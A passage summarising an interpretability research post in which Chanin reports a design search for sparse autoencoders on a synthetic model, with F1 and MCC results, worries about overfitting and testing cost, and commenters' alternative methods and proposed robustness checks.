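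Chance can't explain the overall gain, since F1 on this benchmark varies by less than 0.005 between training runs. An SAE trained without labels can also match the probes with only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which Chanin had expected hedging to make impossible. Hedging may still limit how accurately the SAE learns the feature directions, because a decoder of the same width trained on the true feature values reached an MCC of only about 0.87.

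But the search used the true features to decide which designs to keep, which nobody can do with a language model. Chanin suspects that some of the gain comes from overfitting to this synthetic model, and warns against assuming that the changes will help elsewhere. In the first tests on language models, the new encoder seemed to break with the correction set to 0.3, and Chanin couldn't distinguish any effect of smaller corrections from noise. Testing a single change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing, because SAEBench requires many training runs.

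A commenter had run a similar search and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which removed active latents that contributed little to the reconstruction. That F1 is higher than the labelled probes' score, so the probes don't set an upper limit. The commenter hadn't tested the method on a language model either.

Another commenter suggested varying the correlations and the spread of feature frequencies to see whether the same settings still worked. Chanin planned to do this with a set of synthetic models that differ in such properties. A design that did well on all of them would be less likely to depend on one generator's settings, but the synthetic models could still share assumptions that are false for language models, such as that each feature has one fixed direction.
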